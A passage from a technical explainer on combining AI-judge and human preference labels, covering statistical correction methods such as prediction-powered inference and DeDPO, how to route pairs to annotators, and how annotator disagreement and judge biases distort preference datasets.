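|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 8,000 | 50% | 53% | 0 |
| Programs | 2,000 | 30% | 60% | 1,000 |

People prefer the new model on 46% of all pairs. The AI labels alone give 54.4%, and the human labels alone give 30%, because they cover only programs. Using the human label where there is one and the AI label elsewhere gives 51.4%, so the developer would wrongly conclude that people slightly prefer the new model.

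### The corrected estimate

The remedy is to keep both labels on the pairs that people saw and use the differences to estimate the judge's error. A label is 1 if it favours the new model and 0 otherwise, N is the number of pairs, and π is the probability that a given pair had of reaching a person:

corrected estimate = mean AI label over all N pairs + (1 / N) × sum over human-labelled pairs of (human label − AI label) ÷ π

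Dividing by π is the importance weighting that HyPAC uses. Each program had π = 0.5, so each human-labelled program counts twice. The human label is 0.3 lower than the AI label on average, so the correction is 1,000 × (−0.3) ÷ 0.5 ÷ 10,000, or −6 points, which lowers the estimate from 54.4% to 48.4%.

That is still 2.4 points too high. No everyday question could reach a person, so the labels contain no evidence of the judge's 3-point lean on those questions. If each one had a 2% chance of reaching a person, people would label about 160 of them, and each would count 50 times. On average, the correction would then lower the estimate by another 2.4 points, to 46%.

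To see why this works for any judge, take a single pair. With probability π, it contributes the AI label plus the weighted difference. Otherwise, it contributes the AI label alone. On average, it contributes:

π × [AI + (human − AI) ÷ π] + (1 − π) × AI = human

The same holds for every pair, so the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor. But the developer must know π for every pair, and π must always be above zero, which rules out a fixed confidence cut-off. If annotators skip pairs, as they did for *Skywork-Reward-V2* when they could not decide, the true probability differs from the recorded one.

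*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed the method for human labels on a random sample, with confidence intervals that are valid whatever model supplies the predictions. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) extended it to samples in which some items are more likely than others to get a human label.

According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the guarantee holds only if the AI predictions are independent of the data used for the estimate. A developer can easily break this condition by tuning the judge's prompt on 500 human labels, or using them as worked examples, and then using the same labels for the correction. The judge will probably agree with humans more on those pairs than elsewhere, so the correction will be too small.

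### Choosing which pairs people see

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any one project. Zrnic and Candès give its variance:

variance = (1 / N) × [variance of human labels + mean of (human − AI)² × (1/π − 1)]

Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 20% of the everyday questions and 40% of the programs. With the 1,160 human labels above, the standard error of the win rate is 2.9 points. Nearly all of it comes from the 160 everyday labels that count 50 times each.

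A better plan compares what an extra dollar achieves on each pair. Raising π slightly reduces the variance in proportion to the expected squared difference divided by π², and the cost is in proportion to the price of the label. Spending is best when the reduction per dollar is equal on all pairs, which happens when:

π is proportional to √(expected (human − AI)² ÷ price of the human label)

With labels of 0 and 1, the expected squared difference between human and AI labels is their disagreement rate. They disagree twice as often on programs as on everyday questions, so at equal prices programs should be 1.4 times as likely to get a human label. The same 1,160 labels would then cover about 15% of the programs and 11% of the everyday questions, and the standard error would fall to 1.4 points. If programmers charged $10 a label and other annotators $1, everyday questions would be more than twice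 as likely as programs to get a human label.

The variance formula can conflict with the allocation rule, which buys no human labels for easy pairs and, at equal prices, prioritizes hard pairs over contested ones. The variance formula gives every pair some chance of a human label and gives contested pairs the highest chance, because the judge and a single annotator disagree on them most. Labels bought to correct a dataset are therefore poorly distributed across pairs for measuring its properties.

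The true disagreement rates are unknown, so Zrnic and Candès use a model's uncertainty in their place. With two options, the uncertainty is twice the probability of the less likely one. Using it is dangerous when the judge is overconfident. If the judge gives 0.999 to a wrong label, π may be around 0.1%, and that pair will count 1,000 times if it reaches a person. Zrnic and Candès limit this risk by mixing in uniform random sampling. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, describe the original method as brittle when uncertainty scores are noisy, and they use the data to learn a smoother rule for choosing π.

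### What 500 human labels are worth

Suppose a developer has AI labels for 10,000 pairs and human labels for a random 500 of them. People and the judge each favour the new model half the time, and they agree on 80% of the pairs, which is about how often the judge and a single annotator would agree in the $2,100 project.

The variance formula gives (1 / 10,000) × (0.25 + 0.20 × 19) = 0.000405. Without the AI labels, it would take about 617 human labels, rather than 500, to reach the same variance. A common variant averages the AI labels over only the 9,500 pairs that people did not label, which makes the 500 human labels equivalent to about 590.

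Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, improve on this with an adjustable weight, λ, on the AI labels:

tuned estimate = mean human label in the sample + λ × (mean AI label over all pairs − mean AI label in the sample)

At λ = 0 the estimate ignores the judge, and at λ = 1 it matches the earlier correction. In this example, the variance is lowest at λ = 0.6, where the 500 labels give the same precision as about 760 labels without the judge. The table shows how the result depends on the judge.

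| Judge's agreement with people | Best λ | Worth of 500 labels at λ = 1 | Worth of 500 labels at the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | 420 | 590 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 617 | 760 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1,163 | 1,276 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 2,083 | 2,169 |

The gain is small because a coin toss would agree with the human labels on 50% of these pairs, so 80% agreement is much less informative than it sounds. The correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and its square, 0.36, is the share of the variation in human labels that the judge accounts for. Only the human labels provide information about the other 64%, so even with unlimited free AI labels, 500 human labels could be worth at most 500 ÷ 0.64, or 781, human labels used alone. The judge would need about 85% agreement to double the value of the human labels.

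A judge that agrees with human annotators less than 75% of the time makes the untuned estimate worse than using no judge. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* reaches nearly the same limit when it accounts for label prices. If AI labels cost a cent, human labels cost a dollar and preferences are evenly split, its formula sends every pair to people at 75% agreement, 20% of pairs at 80% and 8% at 90%. Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, automatically adjust how much they rely on the judge and use only real data when the judge is too inaccurate.

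Gains on real preference data are similarly modest. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) applied PPI++ to 16,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons of 20 language models, with GPT-4o-mini as the main judge. Adding AI labels increased the effective number of human labels by 20% to 35%, depending on the judge.

### Training on corrected labels

Pooled labels distort training in the same way. Suppose 2,000 pairs each contain a neat program with a hidden fault and a messier one that works. People prefer the neat program 10% of the time, and the judge prefers it 80% of the time. If people label a random half of the pairs and the judge labels the rest, the neat program wins 45% of the pooled labels. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on these labels learns only a slight preference for the working program, scoring it 0.2 above the neat one, whereas the human labels alone imply a gap of 2.2.

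Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, build the correction into the training loss. They work with diffusion models, which generate images, and a preference pair there is two images for the same prompt. Let ℓ(label) be the ordinary DPO loss on a pair with that label:

DeDPO loss = mean of ℓ(AI label) over all pairs + mean of [ℓ(human label) − ℓ(AI label)] over the human-labelled pairs

If people label a random sample of the pairs, the expected value of this loss equals the loss computed with human labels for every pair, however wrong the AI labels are, because the AI labels cancel out on average.

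The DPO loss is linear in the label, so the correction amounts to changing the training target of each pair. Pairs without a human label keep the AI label as their target. For the others:

target = AI label + (all pairs ÷ human-labelled pairs) × (human label − AI label)

In the main experiments, people labelled a quarter of the pairs, so the multiplier was 4. Where the two labels agree, the target is that label. Where the person chose 1 and the judge chose 0, the target is 4, and in the opposite case it is −3. Over similar pairs, the targets average to the rate at which people pick the answer, even though individual targets can fall outside the range 0 to 1. For example, if the judge picks an answer 20% of the time and people pick it 90% of the time, the average target is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 3.0 = 0.9.

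An ordinary label pushes the score difference less as the model learns it, but an extreme target such as 4 keeps pushing because the predicted probability can't go above 1. Similar pairs normally counteract this push, but a model that memorises individual pairs could keep widening the gap. Training therefore has to stop early or keep the scores within limits.

The multiplier comes from the sampling probability, whereas the number of times RLTHF repeats human labels was chosen by trial. A constant multiplier is correct only if people label a uniform random sample. When a router chooses the pairs, each pair needs its own multiplier, 1/π, where π is its sampling probability. Pham and colleagues found little gain from weights that vary by pair, but they usually drew the pairs for human labelling uniformly, so their result is weak evidence about routed data.

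### What the DeDPO experiments found

Pham and colleagues trained two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, on two datasets. Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model that can read images, supplied the AI labels and agreed with people on just over 80% of pairs. The table shows PickScore, an automatic score from a reward model trained on human choices between images.

| Training labels | SD 1.5, FiFA | SDXL, FiFA | SD 1.5, HPDv2 | SDXL, HPDv2 |
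|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human, DPO | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| 5,000 human, DPO | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, DPO | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.66 | 22.55 |

On FiFA, DeDPO did as well with 1,250 human labels as ordinary DPO did with 5,000. Pooling human and AI labels without a correction made Stable Diffusion 1.5 slightly worse than training on the 1,250 human labels alone. HPDv2 is a weak test, since quadrupling the human labels there raised the score by at most 0.05.

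Pham and colleagues also tried AI labels from CLIP, an older image-and-text model that agreed with people on only about half of the pairs, no better than guessing. With these labels, ordinary DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell to 21.46, while DeDPO scored 21.90, which shows that the correction protects against a useless judge. DeDPO also beat training on the 1,250 human labels alone by 0.14, even though the CLIP labels contain no information about human preferences. Some of its advantage on Stable Diffusion 1.5 therefore probably comes from something other than the AI labels, such as the larger push on human-labelled pairs. On SDXL, DeDPO with CLIP labels scored 22.57, the same as training on the human labels alone, as the theory predicts.

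The evidence that DeDPO is especially good at removing systematic bias is also weak. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it beat ordinary DPO by 0.20 with Qwen's labels and by 0.23 when the researchers instead flipped 20% of the human labels at random. It seems to help about as much with random noise as with a real judge's bias.

Adding more AI labels barely changed image quality scores. With the number of human labels fixed at about 1,200, DeDPO scored 21.91 with 3,000 AI-labelled pairs, 21.96 with 38,000 and 21.89 with 98,000. Ordinary DPO peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 and then declined to 21.69. This fits the ceiling on the value of AI labels, although that ceiling concerns the precision of a win rate, not image quality.

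Gemini 2.5 Flash, not people, compared the final images for 200 prompts. It preferred SDXL trained with DeDPO over SDXL trained on all 5,000 human labels, by about 57% to 27–31% on general preference and visual appeal. The two models' PickScores were almost identical, so the AI judge may just share some preferences with the AI labeller.

### Probabilities instead of hard labels

Hard labels discard the judge's confidence, so pairs to which it assigns probabilities of 0.55 and 0.98 get the same label. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of one half of the 10,000 pairs and 65% of the other half, or 80% overall. With its hard labels, the 500 human labels give an estimate as precise as 617 human labels would alone, or 760 with tuning. If the judge instead returns probabilities of 0.95 and 0.65 for the responses it prefers in the two halves, the equivalent number is about 870 without any tuning. Probabilities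 lose most of this advantage over hard labels if the judge reasons before answering, because they are then nearly all close to 0 or 1.

Wang and Li (2026) tested this in *Beyond Hard Labels* on three collections of social-science text: news sentences that may express opinion, online comments that may be hate speech, and reports of protests. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B gave a probability for each category, and the researchers derived the hard label from the same response. They then estimated how the categories varied with factors such as a news outlet's politics or a protest's region, and compared these estimates with those from the full set of human labels.

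Without human correction, the probabilities gave more accurate estimates than hard labels in only five of nine combinations of model and dataset. With the correction, they were better in all nine, and the error fell by 3.4% to 20.8%. They were also better in all nine, by 0.6% to 4.1%, with a learned correction, which trains a small model on the sampled human labels to predict what a person would say from the AI's output and other facts about the text.

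The small model must not make predictions for texts whose human labels it was trained on, so Wang and Li split the texts into five parts and make predictions for each part with a model trained on the other four. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a related method for projects that must train their own AI labeller on the few human labels they have. They found it consistently more powerful than setting aside some of the labels for training.

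Wang and Li's table of errors also shows when correction helps. On the hate-speech comments and protest reports, the simple correction with hard labels was less accurate than human labels alone in all six cases, as one would expect without a tuned weight. The learned correction with probabilities was more accurate than human labels alone in all nine. On the protest reports, however, the uncorrected AI labels were more accurate than any corrected version, because the AI's bias was smaller than the noise that 450 human labels added. With the probabilities from GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, the error was 3.80 percentage points without correction and 4.12 with the learned correction.

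The same trade-off applies to estimating a win rate. With 500 random human labels and 80% agreement between the judge and humans, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2 points. If the judge's bias is under 2 points, the raw AI average is likely to be closer to the truth, but the developer can't know the bias is that small without human labels.

Keeping the probabilities saved a modest number of human labels. To reach the same accuracy, the researchers needed 6% to 12% fewer labels for the news sentences, 7% to 11% fewer for the protest reports and 0% to 6% fewer for the hate-speech comments. They did not test preference pairs, but keeping the probabilities costs nothing extra.

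### Splitting the money among several AI judges

A developer may also have several AI judges with different prices and biases. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) studies the related problem of using records from an old policy to estimate how well a new one would work. A policy could be, for example, a rule for choosing a student's next exercise. The records show results only for the exercises that students were given, so AI models guess the results of the others.

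As in the corrected estimate, the real results correct the AI guesses, so a biased source does not bias the answer. Its bias makes the estimate noisier instead. For one action considered alone, the first AI guess helps only if:

bias² ≤ η × [σ² × (n + 1) ÷ n − Δ]

Here n is the number of real results for that action, σ² is their variance, Δ is the extra variance of the AI source, and η is the probability that the old policy chose a different action. The more real results there are, the better the AI source has to be. After the first guess, the outcome depends on both the bias and the noise of the source.

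| Source | Best number of AI guesses |
|---|---|
| Low bias, low noise | As many as the budget allows |
| Low bias, high noise | None or a large batch, since a few make the estimate worse |
| High bias, low noise | A few |
| High bias, high noise | None |

For example, take ten real results with σ² = 25, η = 0.8, and a source with a bias of 2 and Δ = 3. The part of the error that the guesses affect is 2.0 with no guesses, 1.79 with three and 2.06 with ten. Buying more guesses from a cheap source can therefore cancel the improvement from the first few.

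Xiang and colleagues tested their allocation method on a simulated clinic and on a simulation built from 6.1 million records of students' homework, with guesses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Compared with using no AI guesses, the method reduced squared error by 20.6% in the clinic and 10.8% on the student records. When the researchers had to estimate each source's bias and noise from 20 trial guesses per case, the reductions were 19.1% and 8.5%. On the student records, a much simpler rule, which always buys the guess with the largest gain per dollar, achieved almost 99% of the full method's improvement.

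For preference data, this suggests running a small pilot to measure each judge's bias by type of question, then buying labels from whichever judge provides the most information per dollar. Opposite biases in two judges can also cancel out. If one chooses formatted answers 20 points too often and another 10 points too rarely, using the second for two-thirds of the labels removes the average bias. Such pairs are probably uncommon, since four of the five judges in *Judging the Judges* favoured formatting more than people did.

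### Weights, soft labels and records

A developer with routed labels can weight them in several ways.

| Method | Pairs with a human label | Pairs with only an AI label | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Human label, weight 1 | AI label, weight 1 | Keeps the judge's bias on the remaining pairs |
| Human labels only, weighted | Human label, weight 1/π | Left out | Wastes the AI labels |
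| Corrected loss | Adjusted target | AI label | Extreme targets when π is small |

Replacement is the simplest method, and it is reasonable when the judge's remaining errors are few or unsystematic. The corrected loss makes more sense when the judge has a consistent bias and the dataset is large, because more data averages out random errors but not bias. Capping the weight 1/π at, say, 20 makes training steadier but leaves a little bias. With any of these methods, the developer can train on the judge's probabilities, recalibrating them first if the judge is overconfident.

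All of this depends on records that a pipeline can easily lose. A dataset with just a chosen and a rejected answer does not show who labelled each pair or why. For each pair, the developer should keep:

- the AI label as a probability, with the judge's version and prompt
- every human label, with an anonymous code for the annotator
- the probability π that the pair had of reaching a person, recorded at the time of routing
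- whether the judge's prompt or training used the human label

The correction is computed from the differences between human and AI labels on the same pairs, so overwriting the AI label removes the only direct evidence of how the judge errs. This is probably the most common loss of data, because a human label seems to make the AI label redundant. If the records also include the judge's version, a developer who later finds that one version favoured long answers can tell which labels to replace.

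## Pairs on which people disagree

If human annotators seldom see the pairs on which careful people disagree, the dataset can misrepresent people's preferences even when the developer records every label and sampling probability.

### How common disagreement is

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which several people compared the same answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Annotators diverged on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of the MultiPref pairs and 15% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

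These shares alone don't show that the pairs are contested. If four annotators each err independently on 10% of pairs that have a clearly better answer, at least one of them will choose the worse answer on about 34% of those pairs. So the researchers read samples of the diverging pairs and classified the causes of disagreement. The table gives the share of diverging pairs with each cause, and a pair can have several.

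| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answers | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical detail | 10% | 10% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
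| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements. Three of them classified the same 50 examples from each dataset and agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa just under 0.6, so the individual percentages are rough. Mistakes contributed to up to a quarter of the disagreements, and some of those probably involve hard pairs that a more careful annotator would settle.

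Filtering can also remove contested pairs before any routing starts. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, which reduced the dataset from about 12,000 pairs to 10,000.

### One more vote changes little

Suppose a share s of people prefer the more popular of two answers. A randomly chosen person then differs from the majority with probability 1 − s, so:

human advantage = judge error − (1 − s)

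On the question about the brother's fiancée, six people in ten favour one answer, so s is 0.6 and one person's label differs from the majority answer 40% of the time. A judge that picks at random errs 50% of the time, so the human advantage is 10 points. The advantage is smaller for any judge that does better than random. If the judge picks the popular answer three times in four, the advantage is −15 points, and replacing its label with one person's makes the dataset worse by this measure.

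Ranking by human advantage therefore puts contested pairs near the bottom, and in the 10,000-pair project the best plan for $2,100 sent none of them to people. A learned router does the same, because human annotators and the AI judge have similar error rates on these pairs.

The arithmetic is correct, but it counts only departures from the majority as errors. On 100 pairs like the family question, all with a 60–40 split, a judge that always picks the popular side makes no errors by this count, and the preference of four people in ten disappears from the data. A Bradley–Terry reward model would learn a score gap of 0.41 from labels that split 60 to 40, but if all 100 labels favour one side, the gap keeps growing until training stops.

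### A judge that does not hesitate

A router that uses the judge's confidence could still send contested pairs to people if that confidence were low. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it is, with a widely used judge prompt that allows ties. The table shows how often the judge picked a winner.

| Annotators' view of the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a better answer | 73.1% | 64.6% |
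| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly preferred opposite answers | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner as often on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner 7 points less often when annotators disagreed, but this difference disappeared on the pairs with the strongest disagreement. This test counts only ties, so it may miss information in the judge's probabilities. Jung and colleagues did find that people agreed less on pairs where the AI judges were unsure.

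Reward models' scores don't identify these pairs either. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses predicts disagreement. On MultiPref, the AUROC (0.5 is chance) was 0.494 for one large public reward model, 0.400 for another and 0.458 for a Bradley–Terry model they trained on majority labels. A developer who relabels the pairs with the smallest gaps will therefore find contested pairs no more often than by picking at random.

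The judge also consistently favours certain kinds of answer on diverging pairs, where annotators disagreed. On such pairs from a set of potentially harmful prompts, when one answer complied and the other refused, the judge preferred the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both answers refused, refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of comparisons and lost 12%, while those that plainly stated an inability to comply won 22% and lost 71%.

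The pattern also appears in WildBench, a benchmark of real user prompts that an AI judge scores. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts that their own model rated most divisive. On 21 of them, some answers complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge always preferred the complying answer. In six cases a model asked the user to clarify an unclear prompt, and that response lost in five of them. A developer who leaves such pairs to an AI judge trains the model to comply, and to guess what unclear prompts mean, without having decided that it should.

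### When uncertainty fills the human queue

Where the judge does hesitate, contested pairs have the opposite effect and crowd the human queue. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates two sources of uncertainty about the next human label:

total uncertainty = expected disagreement among people + ignorance of how people split

Uncertainty about which response people prefer comes partly from a lack of data and partly from disagreement among people. More labels reduce only the first part, so a router that ranks pairs by total uncertainty spends much of its budget on pairs where people will still disagree however many labels it buys.

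Lail's model treats the judge's predicted split as if it were a number of human labels, adds the real labels, and estimates the split from the total. Suppose a prediction counts as five labels. On pair X, the judge predicts an even split, and ten people have voted five each way. On pair Y, it predicts 80–20, and nobody has voted. Another label reduces the expected squared error about 4.5 times as much on Y as on X, because the estimate for Y rests on the equivalent of five labels and the estimate for X on the equivalent of 15. Total uncertainty still ranks X first, because a vote is most uncertain when the split is even.

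The test used ChaosNLI, in which 100 annotators judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, predicted how the annotators' labels would split on 3,113 items, and each item started with between 0 and 10 human labels. Each rule then chose a tenth of the items to receive more labels.

| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
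| Greatest ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest human labels so far | 14.3 |
| Greatest total uncertainty | 8.2 |

Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty, but choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well. The judge was almost equally unfamiliar with every item, so the model had little to use besides label counts. The advantage also disappeared at smaller budgets. Label counts don't help a developer whose pairs have no human labels yet, so this evidence mainly supports not buying more votes in later rounds for pairs that already have ten.

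The judge's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy in a separate test with simulated dice, where GPT-5.6 Terra predicted the rolls from a description of each die. With no useful description, its error was large and its confidence averaged 91 out of 100. With a strong description, its predictions were almost exact, but its confidence averaged 15.

A single dataset can contain both problems. Where the judge has a consistent bias, such as favoring formatting or compliance, it labels contested pairs with high confidence, so they don't go to human annotators. The other contested pairs do go to annotators, which leaves them less time for hard pairs where they could have found a bug.

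### Whether a person's label helps

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested whether AI models and people struggle with the same texts. They took yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 political science papers, with 100 texts each. Thirteen language models and the three researchers applied the same written rules without discussing difficult cases.

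For each text, Nakamura and colleagues held out one person and checked whether the other two agreed. In the seven tasks where people were more consistent, the models matched the held-out person on about 89% of the texts when the other two agreed and 66% when they disagreed. In the other seven tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%. The models also disagreed with each other more on texts that split people. The paper measures this disagreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models answering yes. In the more consistent tasks, it averaged 0.075 on texts where people agreed and 0.250 on texts where they disagreed. A vote of 11 to 2 gives about 0.26, so the models were usually far from an even split even when people disagreed.

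They argue that much of the disagreement between people and AI comes from ambiguous texts or rules, and that a human label should not automatically count as correct. If so, routing a text to one more person may not help. When two people split on a yes-or-no question, the third person's label decides the majority. The models matched that label 66% of the time, while the first two people averaged 50%. That comparison is unfair to people because the test used only texts on which those two disagreed. A fair test needs a fourth person's label, which the study did not have.

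The likely result for a fourth person depends on how people in general would split:

chance that two random people agree = s² + (1 − s)²

chance that a person agrees with a judge that always picks the popular answer = s

If the models always picked the popular answer, their 66% match rate would mean a split of 66–34, and a fourth person would match the third only 55% of the time. If the real split on most of these texts were 90–10, a fourth person would match the third 82% of the time and would label better than the models. The results can't distinguish these cases, but they give no reason to expect a large gain from one more human label.

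A label from a randomly chosen person is a fair sample of people's preferences, while the judge's label is not. A single human label may be a poor guide to its pair, but over 100 pairs on which people split 60–40, such labels will favour the majority's choice about 60 times, whereas the judge might favour it 95 times. Sending contested pairs to people therefore reveals little about each pair but makes the dataset reflect the split in preferences much more accurately. A router that counts disagreement with the majority as error doesn't measure that benefit.

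Some disagreement also comes from unclear instructions, which a developer can fix. For one task, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several recent models agreed with people at between 0.54 and 0.64, but two small, older models did worse with the longer rules.

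The same remedy needs more care with preference pairs. Differences in length are the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. A rule that tells annotators to prefer the shorter of two complete answers would raise agreement on those pairs, but the labels would then record the developer's taste. The study's evidence is also indirect, because its texts were political, its labels had two fixed meanings, and its human coders were untrained for the tasks. However, the models agreed with those coders more closely than paid crowd workers did.

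### Errors that concentrate in one group

Raising the cut-off can also help some groups of pairs far less than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, showed this on five image and text datasets. In each, the models relied on a shortcut that usually worked, such as treating negation words as a sign that two sentences contradict each other. The researchers compared groups of items where the shortcut worked with groups where it failed.

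On the sentence pairs, raising the cut-off until the model answered only half of the items increased accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. In recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell as the cut-off rose, and the model was often most confident there when it was wrong.

For example, suppose a judge that favours neat formatting labels a group of 100 pairs. It gets 40 right, 10 of them with high confidence, and 60 wrong, 25 of them with high confidence. A strict confidence cut-off accepts the 35 high-confidence labels, and only 29% of those are right. A group benefits when the router sends many of its pairs to people, so the group at risk is one whose wrong labels come with high confidence.

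Studies since then have found the problem with language models too, though it doesn't appear everywhere:

- Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested three small models on multiple-choice questions. When the mix of question groups changed moderately, a single cut-off exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials.
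- *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reviews earlier work and warns that uncertainty concentrates in under-represented groups, so withholding uncertain predictions can widen existing gaps.
- *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) found little difference by gender in a model that predicts students' answers. With a cut-off that withheld 20% of predictions, the rate was 19–22% for each gender. It was 15–18% for younger year groups and 22–29% for older ones, probably because older students get harder questions.

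The last result concerns how often the model abstained, so it doesn't show whether the accepted predictions were equally accurate across groups.

Salem and colleagues solved the problem with separate cut-offs on the easier of their two benchmarks, where two of the three models never exceeded the limit in 500 trials. But the share of questions those models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. A similar fall on 10,000 preference pairs would send another 2,200 to 3,700 pairs to people, at a dollar or more each. On the harder benchmark, one of the two models stopped answering altogether and the other still slightly exceeded the limit. Their method also needs at least 30 calibration examples in each group. Jones and colleagues instead trained models to do equally well on every group, which a developer who rents a judge through an API can't do.

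The groups above consist of questions or of the people being assessed, but groups of annotators also matter, because a judge may match some people's views better than others'. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared judges' choices with the most common label in each demographic group. Gaps between racial groups remained for instruction-tuned models, which developers normally use as judges, and prompting these models with a group's description changed almost nothing. A developer who wants a minority's view on contested pairs therefore has to ask its members.

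### Several raters on fewer pairs

A developer needs several votes on a pair to find out how people split on it. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a fixed number of ratings between more items and more raters per item. They fitted a simulator to real ratings of toxicity, chatbot safety, offensiveness and job-related tweets, then looked for the smallest number of ratings that could reliably distinguish a good model from a slightly worse one.

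The best way to divide ratings between items and raters depended on the measure. For scoring models against the majority vote, one or two raters per item were usually best. For comparing the full spread of answers, the smallest budgets nearly always had more than ten raters per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for practitioners, Korn and Welty (2026) say that the usual one to five raters are often too few and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if the developer divides them well.

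The recommendation is weaker than it looks for someone building a dataset. For toxicity, the best plan for the full spread was 1,000 ratings with 120 raters per comment, which covers only about eight comments. That can work in a simulator that draws all comments from one simple distribution, but eight preference pairs can't represent a varied dataset. On the real datasets, the confidence interval for the same comparison was narrowest with one to eight raters. The researchers didn't check the simulated results by collecting new data, and their goal was to evaluate models, not to train them.

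A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), took into account that the same rater behaves similarly across items, and the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 for chatbot safety and from 9 to 20 for toxicity, on at least one measure.

There is less evidence about training. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli trained models on ChaosNLI with varying numbers of annotators per item. About 10 annotators were enough for the models to match how people split, but they needed 20 to 50 to reliably rank items by how much people disagreed.

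Small panels often miss a contested pair completely. The table gives the chance that every member of a panel picks the same answer.

| Panel size | 60–40 split | 90–10 split |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 82% |
| 3 | 28% | 73% |
| 5 | 9% | 59% |
| 10 | 1% | 35% |

With three raters, more than a quarter of pairs with a 60–40 split get unanimous votes, and more than a quarter of the clear pairs get split votes. Ten raters distinguish the two kinds much better, but at a dollar a label, the $2,000 for human labels would then cover only 200 pairs. At MultiPref's rate, 3,900 pairs would diverge, and ten labels for each would cost $39,000. It makes sense to use ten raters on a small sample, to learn which kinds of question divide people, and to collect single labels for everything else.

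### Storing the split

A developer who already has several votes on a pair can store all of them at no extra cost and use the share of votes for the preferred response as a soft label in training. A 6–4 vote then gives a label of 0.6 instead of 1.

Training on individual votes doesn't by itself teach a reward model which pairs divide people. When Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model on every vote in MultiPref, it became less decisive, giving the chosen answer an average probability of 0.67 on agreed pairs, down from 0.79. But its AUROC for identifying diverging pairs was 0.438, still no better than chance. A model that gives each answer a single score can't distinguish a pair on which everyone is indifferent from one on which half the people strongly prefer each answer.

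Their alternative predicts a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, where σ reflects how much people's opinions of that answer vary. The model treats the difference between the two answers' rewards as an annotator's judgement. A difference within 0.5 of zero is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a strong one.

Suppose two answers have independent rewards with means of 1.0 and 0.8. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the model predicts that 71% of people will call the pair a tie. If both are 1.5, it predicts that 27% will strongly prefer the first answer and 21% the second. An ordinary reward model would give the same gap of 0.2 in both cases.

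The table compares the approaches. Accuracy is the share of individual annotators' preferences that the model predicts correctly.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
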